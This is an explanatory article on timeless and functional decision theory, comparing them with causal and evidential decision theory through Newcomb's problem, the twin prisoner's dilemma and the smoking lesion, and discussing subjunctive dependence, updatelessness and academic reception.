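# Timeless and functional decision theory: is acausal reasoning coherent?

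## What are timeless and functional decision theory, and what is in dispute?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are closely related accounts of how a rational agent chooses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published TDT in 2010. He and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published FDT in 2017. Under both theories, an agent should choose as if she were settling the output of her reasoning everywhere that reasoning takes place, whether in her own head, in the head of a near-copy, or in the notes of someone who predicted her choice last week. People call this acausal reasoning because the agent gives weight to things that her act does not cause. Most philosophers who have written about it think it is a mistake, and a few think it has no clear content.

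An agent's utility for an outcome is a number representing how much she wants it. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theorists largely agree that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating it.

Two theories of rational choice dominate the field. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on her doing it, treating the act as evidence about the rest of the world. The two theories recommend the same act in ordinary choices, but they can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

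### Three test cases

The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who was right in 99% of earlier rounds put the million in box B if she expected the agent to leave box A behind, and otherwise left it empty. She has since gone away. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

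A CDT agent takes both boxes, because nothing she does now can alter what is in box B, and whatever it holds, she ends up $1,000 richer by also taking box A. Philosophers call this dominance reasoning. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, illustrates it with a version in which box B has no back, so a friend on the other side can already see whether the money is there. An EDT agent takes only box B, because learning that she had done so would make it 99% likely that the box is full. So EDT agents mostly get a million dollars, and CDT agents mostly get a thousand. Causal theorists do not think this refutes CDT, because on their view the predictor has simply chosen to reward irrational people, much as an eccentric might pay a fortune to anyone who believes that the sky is green.

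The second case is a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. The agent and her twin cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The CDT agent reasons that her choice has no effect on her twin's, and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each. The EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation is evidence that her twin will cooperate too. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is a form of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the opaque box.

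EDT looks like the better guide to getting rich in those cases, but the smoking lesion problem favors CDT. Imagine that smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Nobody can observe or control whether they have the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The CDT agent smokes because smoking does her no harm. The EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. But abstaining doesn't change whether she has it, so she only loses the pleasure of smoking.

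Yudkowsky's version replaces cigarettes with chewing gum, which may help readers who find it hard to ignore that real cigarettes kill. A gene called CGTA makes people prone both to throat abscesses and to chewing gum, but the gum itself protects against abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing is clearly the better choice because it lowers the risk for both groups, even though it is also evidence that the chewer carries the gene.

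Some defenders of EDT deny that their theory leads to abstaining. According to the "tickle defence", the agent can already feel the urge to smoke and learns everything she can about the lesion from that urge, so smoking gives her no further evidence that she has it. But proponents of this defence generally think that the same reasoning leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Other defenders, such as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, argue that EDT would go wrong only in a very odd medical case.

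| | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Defect | Smoke |
| EDT (standard form) | One box | Cooperate | Abstain |
| TDT and FDT | One box | Cooperate | Smoke |

### How one rule could give "one box" and "smoke"

An agent who repeatedly faced Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion would do best, in money and health, by taking one box and smoking. Neither of the established theories, CDT and EDT, recommends both. In each problem, a process that the agent's act does not affect determines whether she gets a large benefit (the million or good health), and she then decides whether to take a smaller, certain one (the thousand or the pleasure of smoking). A CDT agent ignores the correlation between her act and that process in both problems, while an EDT agent takes it into account in both. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in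 1978 that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike, either by two-boxing and smoking or by one-boxing and abstaining.

Robert Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy, was a two-boxer. He challenged one-boxers to say what difference between Newcomb's problem and lesion-type medical cases makes it right to follow dominance reasoning only in the latter. He thought that even if they could name no difference, the matter would not be settled, because two-boxers would then have to explain why the medical cases seem so clear and Newcomb's problem does not.

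Yudkowsky first argues by CDT's own standards that Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem differ. If a CDT agent could make binding commitments before the predictor studied her, she would commit to taking one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill it. She would decline to commit to not smoking, because that would not reduce her chance of cancer. This undermines the claim that the two problems are essentially the same, but it does not show that one-boxing is right for someone who has made no such commitment. Most two-boxers readily accept that one should commit to one-boxing beforehand if possible.

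Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a predictor from a lesion on the grounds that the predictor accurately models how the agent reasons and reads off the result, while a lesion models nothing. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both display 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048, although neither display affects the other, and it makes no sense to suppose that the sum could come out differently on only one continent. In their comparison, the sum corresponds to the agent's decision function, which maps her beliefs, goals and observations to an act. The agent computes this function now, and the predictor computed it, or a close approximation, earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two things are related by subjunctive dependence when both would differ if a function that they both reflect had a different output.

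In every case, the FDT agent asks which output of her decision function goes with the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, she imagines the function returning "one box", in which case the predictor very probably foresaw this and filled box B. She then imagines it returning "both boxes", in which case box B is very probably empty. She therefore takes one box. Against her twin, she imagines both of them cooperating or both defecting, so she cooperates. When offered the cigarette, she imagines the same chance of cancer either way, because cancer does not depend on her decision function, so she smokes. The predictor's 1% error rate weakens the link between prediction and act but does not remove it, just as two calculators would still almost always agree if one had a rare fault.

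TDT gives the same three answers for much the same reason. It is distinctive in adding nodes for abstract computations to a causal diagram and treating the agent's choice as one of those nodes.

FDT and EDT agree about the standard Newcomb's problem, but they would disagree if the predictor used cruder methods. Suppose she never models the agent's reasoning and only looks up whether the agent once studied under a professor who two-boxes, which happens to correlate with taking both boxes. A critical blog essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, gives this example and takes FDT to favour two-boxing in it. For an FDT agent, the professor is like the lesion. FDT therefore depends heavily on distinguishing a model of the agent's reasoning from a mere correlate of it.

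### Where the theories came from

The physicist William Newcomb devised what is now called Newcomb's problem, and Nozick published the first philosophical discussion of it in 1969. The dispute that followed split decision theory into causal and evidential branches, though never quite cleanly. Nozick himself proposed that a prudent agent should calculate both causal and evidential utility and weight them. In 2007 Andy Egan described what he saw as fatal problems for both theories and hoped for a third.

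Candidates for a third theory soon came from outside the universities. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* gives the dates. Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a discussion site that became the centre of the self-described rationalist community, in February 2009. On 13 August of that year Wei Dai posted "Towards a New Decision Theory" there, the origin of what is now called updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent chooses by how good an output is from the prior standpoint, without conditioning on what she has observed. Yudkowsky had posted "Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory" by 20 August, when Gary Drescher, whose 2006 book *Good and Real* had explored related ideas, proposed a variant in the comments. The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, published Yudkowsky's long paper on TDT in 2010. In February 2010 Dai amended his proposal so that the agent compares whole policies,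 rules that specify which act to take for each possible observation, instead of single acts.

The FDT paper appeared online in October 2017, but a philosophy journal rejected it. One referee, the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, later published his complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the paper had already been revised once, and the editors turned it down. Schwarz insists that the reason was not that Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders. He thought that they made a significant point but stated it unclearly, defined their central notion too thinly, and placed the theory poorly among earlier proposals by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher that it closely resembles. He also says that top journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, so the rejection alone is weak evidence about the theory's merit.

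Levinstein and Soares eventually presented FDT in a leading journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). They offered it as a way to avoid counterexamples to CDT and to EDT, including a new one in which, they argue, the best act is one that causal dominance rules out.

### Who accepts them

In the autumn of 2020, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 philosophers about Newcomb's problem for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 714 of them (40%) skipped the question or said that they did not know the problem well enough to answer. Of the other 1,071, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and about 30% gave some other answer.

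Decision theorists are less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post that breaks the answers down by field, reports that 73% of them favour two boxes and 21% favour one. That is only 48 people, so roughly 35 against 10, but the gap is wide enough that the small number hardly matters. People outside philosophy seem to lean the other way. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, another LessWrong post, summarises Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein's review of all the polls they could find, in which other groups were more evenly split and mostly favoured one box.

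Evidential decision theorists also take one box, so a vote for one-boxing does not show support for FDT. The only evidence of how many people support FDT itself is impressions. The blog essay quoted above calls it the rationalists' decision theory "du jour" and puts the number of academic decision theorists who adopt it at "literally zero". Its author originally allowed for one exception, Benjamin Levinstein, who co-wrote the *Journal of Philosophy* article, but corrected the text after learning that Levinstein does not hold the view either. This estimate rests on one opponent's acquaintance with the field, and he leans towards CDT. Still, the surveyed specialists' preference for two boxes makes it plausible that FDT has very few academic supporters.

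It is unclear why the two communities diverge so sharply. The LessWrong post on the survey, written by a one-boxer who finds the specialists "astonishingly wrong", considers an explanation some people offer, that rationalists identify with their algorithm and academics with their bodies. The survey provides little support for this. Of the 18 decision theorists in its narrower sample who answered a question about personal identity, 67% favoured the psychological view, which bases identity on mental continuity, and only 17% favoured the biological view.

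### What the charge of incoherence could mean

"Acausal reasoning is illogical" can express at least three complaints, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

The charge of incoherence may be a complaint about influence. The predictor has left and the box is shut, so anyone who takes one box in order to make it full seems to believe that she can affect the past. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that her physical act doesn't change what is in the box. But they maintain that the prediction depends, in a sense, on what she will do, and that a lesion does not. The dispute is over whether a chooser can use this dependence or whether it is just a correlation.

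The complaint may instead be about definition. An agent whose decision function returns "one box" has to consider what would be the case if it returned "both boxes". But a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so she is supposing something impossible, as if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. Schwarz objects that we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions, and notes that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves flag this as the main open question for FDT. The difficulty would remain for someone with no qualms about influence. She might grant that the prediction depends on her reasoning in some legitimate sense and still not know how to work out what follows from a false sum.

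The complaint may instead be about FDT's advice. If both boxes are transparent and an FDT agent can see the million in box B, she still leaves the thousand behind. Similarly, she refuses to pay off a blackmailer even when paying would be cheap. Schwarz calls such recommendations insane, but he concedes that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. A theory with no spooky influence and precise definitions could still give terrible advice, which would make it wrong but not incoherent. The blog essay argues both that FDT yields no definite recommendations and that its recommendations are absurd. Strictly, both charges cannot hold of the same theory, so the second has to be aimed at the verdicts that FDT's defenders claim for it, assuming they can somehow supply the missing definition.

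## How do the two theories arrive at a decision?

TDT and FDT take most of their method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect. An agent who follows either theory draws a diagram of her situation. For each option, she changes one thing in the diagram, works out what else would change, and notes how good the result is. Then she picks the option with the best result. A CDT agent can follow the same steps, but she changes a different thing, and her diagram leaves some things out.

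### Seeing a wet sidewalk and making one

A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. In Yudkowsky's example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Each variable has probabilities that depend only on its direct causes, and multiplying these gives the probability of a complete scenario. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it is summer, an 80% chance of no rain in summer, a 30% chance that the sprinkler is on in summer, a 99% chance that the sprinkler alone wets the sidewalk, and an 80% chance that a wet sidewalk is slippery. The chance of all five together is about 4.8%.

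Someone who sees a wet sidewalk should think it more likely that it has rained, but someone who wets the sidewalk with a bucket of water should not. Pearl's "do" operation captures this difference. To work out the effect of do(wet), one sets the wetness variable to "wet", deletes the arrows that run into it, and recomputes the variables downstream, which here means only slipperiness. The probabilities for the season, the rain and the sprinkler don't change.

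An EDT agent treats her own act as evidence, as she would a wet sidewalk that suggests it has rained. She updates her beliefs about everything correlated with the act, including its causes. A CDT agent treats her act as an intervention, like wetting the sidewalk with a bucket, which gives her no reason to think it has rained. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learned that a sensible person had taken the $1, we might suspect that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But someone who is still choosing should not expect taking the $1 to make such a man appear. She would just end up with $99 less. Causal and functional decision theorists agree on this, so both intervene on the graph, whereas EDT agents only condition on the act.

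### What TDT adds to the graph

Ordinary causal graphs give bad answers when someone is unsure of the result of a calculation. Yudkowsky imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both and knows that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, but she hasn't worked out which. The two displays will light up at the same time, too far apart for any signal to pass between them.

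In a standard causal graph, two such displays can be correlated only through a shared cause, and the correlation should vanish once the observer knows everything about the shared causes. She already knows every relevant physical fact about the calculators, so the graph makes the displays independent, with a 25% chance that Mongolia shows 669186 while Neptune shows 669168. On those odds, a ticket paying $100 if that happens would be worth $25, but no sensible person would pay even ten cents for it.

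TDT's first change to the graph fixes this by adding a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. An observer who sees one display can now infer the result, and therefore what the other display shows. Yudkowsky calls this result the "Platonic" output, but he denies claiming that numbers exist somewhere and push electrons around. The node represents the observer's ignorance of the result, which follows the same rules as ignorance of a physical cause. An observer who could see every logical consequence of her beliefs would not need the node.

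The second change is to treat the agent's own choice as a node of this kind. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, a human mind running on a computer, who plays Newcomb's problem. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and run the copy in an identical environment to see what it chooses. They fill box B only if the copy takes one box. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. In TDT's graph, a single node stands for the output of Andy's reasoning. Arrows run from that node to the copy's choice and to Andy's choice at 8 a.m., and another arrow runs from the copy's choice to box B.

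Yudkowsky argues that causal theorists already rely on something like this graph when they watch other people play. Suppose Bob, a CDT agent, has watched a thousand games. When he sees a player take only one box, he confidently predicts that the box will be full. But when his own turn comes, he cuts the links between his act and its causes, so he uses a different graph from the one that worked for the thousand games. If the predictor works by copying him, Bob also imagines that he and his copy give different answers to the same problem, which he knows is impossible.

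The first half of this argument seems weak to causal theorists, who can reply that an intervention is supposed to depart from the graph used for prediction, as it does in the example of the person with the bucket. The second half is harder to answer, although a TDT agent's own supposition, that a fixed calculation had a different result, is awkward too. Yudkowsky also grants that accepting his graph doesn't require accepting his rule for choosing. A causal theorist could use the graph for all her forecasts but, when choosing, still intervene on the physical act at 8 a.m.

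Under TDT, the agent intervenes on the computation instead. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a short summary that Yudkowsky posted in 2009, breaks this rule into three steps. The agent first draws a graph that includes nodes for the unknown results of known computations. She then takes as given whatever she knows about the starting state of her own decision computation, such as her character and upbringing. This fixes which reasoner she is, so only the conclusion of her reasoning remains open. Finally, for each available act, she sets the node for that conclusion to the act, recomputes everything downstream, and calculates the expected utility. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

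Most predictors don't run an exact copy of the agent's computation. For a predictor that is reliable but not exact, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and gives that arrow a probability of error. He calls his reasons for this "somewhat ad-hoc". He suspects that graphs of this type are the wrong tool for representing uncertainty about related pieces of mathematics, but he leaves the search for a better one to others.

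### The three formulas

FDT keeps TDT's basic plan. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with what EDT, CDT and FDT have in common. For each act, an agent needs to know how likely each outcome would be if she did it, so she constructs a hypothetical version of the world in which she does. She then takes the average utility of the outcomes in that hypothetical. The three theories differ only in how she should construct it:

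- EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

P is the probability distribution that represents the agent's beliefs, x is what she has observed, and a is any act available to her. ACT and OBS are the variables in her model for what she does and what she sees. V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the expectation, or probability-weighted average. The vertical bar means "given", and "argmaxₐ" means "the act a that maximizes what follows".

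In a CDT agent's graph G, the arrows represent causation. An FDT agent's graph also has arrows for logical and mathematical dependence, and her beliefs P cover the outputs of functions as well as physical facts. For example, she might have a variable for 6288 + 1048 and assign most of its probability to 7336.

The EDT agent conditions on her act, the CDT agent intervenes on her act, and the FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function. The three calculations give the same number whenever the act causes everything correlated with it.

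The FDT formula is not circular, although "FDT" appears on both sides. The second appearance, in quotation marks here and underlined in the original, is only the name of a node in the agent's model. She can use the name without already knowing what FDT recommends, just as a student can write "let n be the answer" before finding the answer.

The name is still odd because it describes the model that contains it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. Programmers use the same trick, known as quining, to write programs that print their own source code. TDT avoids an endless regress in a similar way, by having the agent assume in turn that her computation yields each possible act and look at what follows. She never has to run the whole computation inside itself. This shows that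 the formula is not viciously circular, but it leaves open whether an agent can sensibly assume an output that her function does not have.

### Newcomb's problem in figures

Yudkowsky and Soares use three agents: Eve follows EDT, Carl follows CDT and Fiona follows FDT. Each faces a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

Eve conditions on each act in turn. Given that she takes one box, there is a 99% chance that it contains the million:

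0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Given that she takes both, the chance is only 1%:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So Eve takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares print the first of these values as $999,000 in one place, but by their own probabilities it should be $990,000.

Carl intervenes on his act. His act doesn't affect the prediction, so the chance p that box B is full stays the same whichever act he considers. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore $1,000 better whatever p is.

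Fiona intervenes on the output of her decision function, and both her act and the prediction depend on that output. The chance that box B is full is 99% if she sets the output to "one box" and 1% if she sets it to "both boxes". She gets the same two values as Eve and takes one box.

| | Chance that box B is full if the agent takes one box | Value of one box | Chance that box B is full if the agent takes both | Value of both |
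|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve (EDT) | 99% | $990,000 | 1% | $11,000 |
| Carl (CDT) | p | p × $1,000,000 | p | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Fiona (FDT) | 99% | $990,000 | 1% | $11,000 |

If Carl knows how he reasons, he should expect the predictor to have foreseen that he would take both boxes, which puts his p at about 1%. He then values taking both boxes at $11,000, as Eve and Fiona do. But he thinks taking one box would be worth only $10,000, while they think it would be worth $990,000. The three therefore disagree about how much a two-boxer would have earned by taking one box.

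Eve and Fiona reach the same figures by different methods, and Eve's can fail. If she is already certain that she will take both boxes, she assigns zero probability to taking one. The probabilities conditional on taking one box are then undefined, so the formula skips that option and she takes both. Fiona avoids this problem because she can set a node to a new value even if she is certain of its value.

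Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the common objection that Fiona should change her mind at the last moment and take both boxes. She is almost sure that she will take only box B, so she is about 99% sure that it is full. But to evaluate taking both, she has to suppose that her decision function returns "both boxes", and under that supposition box B is probably empty. Carl would say that she should keep her actual belief that the box is full when she considers taking both. Her formula doesn't allow this, but it gives Carl no independent reason to agree.

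### Why the cancer gets no arrow

Eve and Carl can reuse their models of Newcomb's problem for the smoking lesion by changing the labels. The lesion replaces the predisposition to take both boxes, cancer replaces the prediction, and survival replaces the full box. Eve values abstaining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she abstains. Carl finds that smoking is $1,000 better whatever his chance of having cancer, so he smokes.

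Fiona needs a new graph for the lesion problem. In Newcomb's problem, her decision function had arrows to both her act and the prediction, because the predictor models her reasoning. The lesion does not model her reasoning, so the new graph has an arrow from her decision function to her act but none to the cancer.

But the lesion still has to influence her act, or smoking and cancer would not be correlated. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it changes her desires. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1, a mild dislike, if she doesn't. An agent's decision function depends on her desires, so the graph needs one node for FDT's output given the smoker's desires and another for its output given the non-smoker's. The lesion determines which node controls her act. Fiona cannot tell which desires she has.

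Suppose that she actually has the smoker's desires. Let r be the probability that she has the lesion, and let q be the probability that FDT would return "smoke" given the other set of desires. Having the lesion leaves her a 1% chance of escaping cancer, worth $10,000, and lacking it leaves her a 99% chance, worth $990,000. Her two options then come to:

- Smoke: r × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − r) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
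- Abstain: r × $10,000 + (1 − r) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The terms for cancer are the same in both lines, so they cancel. Smoking is better by r × $1,000, where $1,000 is the value of the pleasure of smoking and r is the chance that the node she is setting controls what she does. If the chance of a lesion is one half, smoking is better by $500.

This calculation yields the promised combination of one-boxing and smoking, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lesion problem flawed. The agent has to choose without knowing what she wants. The problem is also unfair to Eve, because if she lived among other EDT agents, none of them would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. Yudkowsky had noticed the same flaw in his chewing-gum version. Once people who followed CDT read the research, they would all chew gum, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. To keep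 the correlation, he had to imagine a population in which carriers and non-carriers make decisions by different methods. Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to drop the lesion problem. It shows clearly how FDT's graph works, but it is not strong evidence against EDT.

### Observations, acts and policies

In TDT, UDT and FDT, the agent chooses the output of a computation. The theories differ in whether she conditions on what she has seen and whether she chooses a single act or a whole policy.

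A TDT agent chooses an act in light of what she knows. The formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* evaluates each act given the "rest of universe". A UDT agent does not condition on her observations. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes her as a program that takes all her memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. He also treats the world as a program that runs the agent's program somewhere inside it. For each possible output, the agent works out how the worlds she cares about would unfold if her program returned that output on that input. She weights those worlds by her prior probabilities and picks the output that does best on average.

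Dai applies this to counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The coin lands heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If the predictor is always right, an agent whose program returns "pay" when it sees heads ends up with nothing in the heads world and $10,100 in the tails world, an average of $5,050. If the program returns "refuse", she ends up with $100 in both. A UDT agent therefore pays. An agent who first conditions on the coin having landed heads gives the tails world no weight and keeps her $100.

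UDT agents can still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, a UDT agent guesses the colours of balls drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white. After the first ball comes out red, the agent scores best on average over all possible orders by giving a 4/9 chance that the next is red, which is also what ordinary updating gives.

It is less clear how strictly TDT agents update. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* grants that UDT may have solved a problem that TDT leaves open. But it claims that a TDT agent would pay a driver the money she had promised him for rescuing her from the desert. She pays after the rescue, when paying can only cost her, so it is hard to see why she would do so if she fully conditioned on having been saved.

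FDT follows UDT in not conditioning on observations. The CDT formula conditions on "OBS = x", but in the FDT formula x appears only in the name of a node. If Fiona sees x, she intervenes on the node for what FDT returns on x, and likewise for any other observation. This is why she leaves the extra thousand behind even when she can see the million.

Dai's first version of UDT and the printed FDT formula both select one output, for the observation the agent has made. Dai switched to whole policies in 2010, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer policies too, although it makes no difference to the problems in their paper. Choosing a policy instead of a single output can matter when copies of an agent have to coordinate. For example, two copies wake up in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and each wins $10 if one presses the left button and the other presses the right. An agent who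 considers only what to do on seeing "1" has no reason to favour either button, and the same goes for "2". An agent who chooses a whole policy can settle on "left in room 1, right in room 2".

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two features of FDT that are easy to run together. They add a node to the causal graph for the agent's policy, which they call her decision rule. They call a theory "updateless" if the agent selects this rule without conditioning on her observations, and "updateful" if she selects an act and does condition on them. They then ask whether she intervenes on a physical variable, as in CDT, or a logical one, as in FDT. Four combinations give different results:

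| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT (updateful, physical) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT (updateless, logical) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless CDT agent takes one box because the prediction depends causally on the decision rule she follows. But she defects against her twin, because physically changing her own rule would leave her twin's unchanged. An FDT agent imagines changing what their shared source code outputs wherever it runs, so she imagines her twin changing too. On this analysis, logical dependence explains why FDT agents cooperate with their twins, and updatelessness explains why they take one box when both boxes are transparent. Someone could accept either feature without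 the other.

If TDT is read as conditioning on observations, it looks like updateful FDT. MacDermott and colleagues don't make that connection, and they say they know of no earlier version of updateful FDT. They find UDT and FDT hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition. UDT is supposed to be evidential, but they think its intended notion of dependence is probably the same as FDT's.

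### Where the graph comes from

Fiona can't work out from these formulas which arrows to draw. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked to define an operation that takes any mathematical statement and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. An agent could then work out for herself how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false, or what would follow if FDT returned "both boxes". They don't know how to define this operation, so they treat the graph of dependencies as an input that whoever applies FDT has to supply.

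CDT's formula also takes its graph as an input, as Yudkowsky complained in 2009 when he said that causal theorists receive theirs like "mana from heaven". But Pearl has explained how to discover causal arrows through observation and experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT and are not sure that Pearl's framework can solve it.

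According to MacDermott and colleagues, a causal theorist could in principle find many agents similar to herself, assign them acts at random in a way that the predictor could not foresee, and record how they fared. The researchers know of no comparable experiment for FDT. Although an experimenter can make someone take both boxes, she cannot change what a fixed function returns.

FDT's verdicts therefore depend heavily on arrows that nobody yet knows how to test. If we remove the arrow that runs from Fiona's decision function to the prediction, her calculation becomes the same as Carl's, and she takes both boxes. If we add a strong enough arrow from her decision function to the cancer, she gives up smoking.

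## Do these theories say that a choice influences things it does not cause?

Fiona takes one box because her graph has an arrow from her decision function to the prediction. Critics often read that arrow as a claim that her choice affects the past. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this, but they also say that the prediction depends on what she decides. Both statements can be true, because "her choice" can mean either the movement of her hand or the conclusion of her reasoning.

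### Two calculators and a scribe

Yudkowsky and Soares extend their example of the two calculators to distinguish subjunctive dependence, in which two things reflect the same function, from causation and coincidence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever one of the calculators displays. Her note depends causally on the display, because she would have written a different number if the display had shown one. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as subjunctive dependence too, so on their account causal dependence is a special case of it. Now suppose the Paris calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. Their colors do not depend on each other in any way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green calculator.

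Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculators can agree without having a common cause. In their example, humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe discover arithmetic independently, and their calculators still agree. This answers a sceptic who suspects that calculators on Earth agree only because they share much of the same history. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a function is, or whether it exists in any deep sense.

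The scribe's note depends on the display, but the display doesn't depend on the note. If she miscopied the number, the calculator would still show 7336. The two calculators' displays don't depend on each other, but both depend on the sum. Fiona's act and the prediction are related in the same way. Under FDT, both depend on the output of her decision function, and she should choose as if she were settling that output. FDT does not imply that the movement of her hand influences the prediction.

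### No signal reaches the predictor

Fiona believes the same physics as Carl. She accepts that information cannot travel backwards in time and that no physical signal passes between her act and the prediction. She just refuses to imagine her act changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same.

The agent can suppose that her decision function returns "one box" without supposing any backward causation, because a function's output has no date. The prediction then leads to the full box by ordinary causation. Levinstein and Soares conclude that the predictor could even have made the forecast before the agent was born.

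Some of the defenders' wording invites the misreading. In their overview, Yudkowsky and Soares have the FDT agent ask which output of her decision procedure "causes the best outcome". Levinstein and Soares say that an agent facing her twin controls her own algorithm's output, and therefore the output of the algorithm her twin runs.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that Carl is the one who imagines something strange. Suppose he faces a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. He thinks that if he had taken only box B, he would have left with nothing, which would mean that the perfect predictor had made a mistake.

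### A twin too far away to signal

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that "control" is the right word, and his main example has no predictor. An AI system runs a deterministic program. Someone copies it exactly, moves the copy light-years away, and gives both systems identical inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard. Each system can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Both choose before any signal could pass between them.

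Whatever the agent writes on its whiteboard, the copy writes on its own. If someone offered the agent ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail. So if the agent wants certain words to appear on a board light-years away, it only has to write them on its own. Carlsmith calls this a kind of control and thinks an agent who ignores it and takes the thousand is making a serious mistake.

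The example is persuasive because the match holds even when the agent chooses on a whim. By contrast, a smoker's lesion would not come and go as she took up and gave up cigarettes on a whim. The idea also has a precedent outside the rationalist community. A commenter on Schwarz's essay mentions a 1991 article by John Leslie, who noted that someone with a perfect clone can ensure that the clone kills a bird with a stone by doing the same herself. Leslie called this "quasi-causation".

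A causal theorist can accept all these facts and still reject the word "control". Two screens showing the same film always match, but neither controls the other. Soares agrees with the causal theorist about this, although he would cooperate with the twin. In his *Notes on can you control the past*, a set of replies to Carlsmith, he says that the shared decision algorithm governs both agents and that neither controls the other. If the copies are exact, he thinks "you" refers to both of them. When asked whether he controls his algorithm's output, he answers that the algorithm controls him. This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote with Levinstein.

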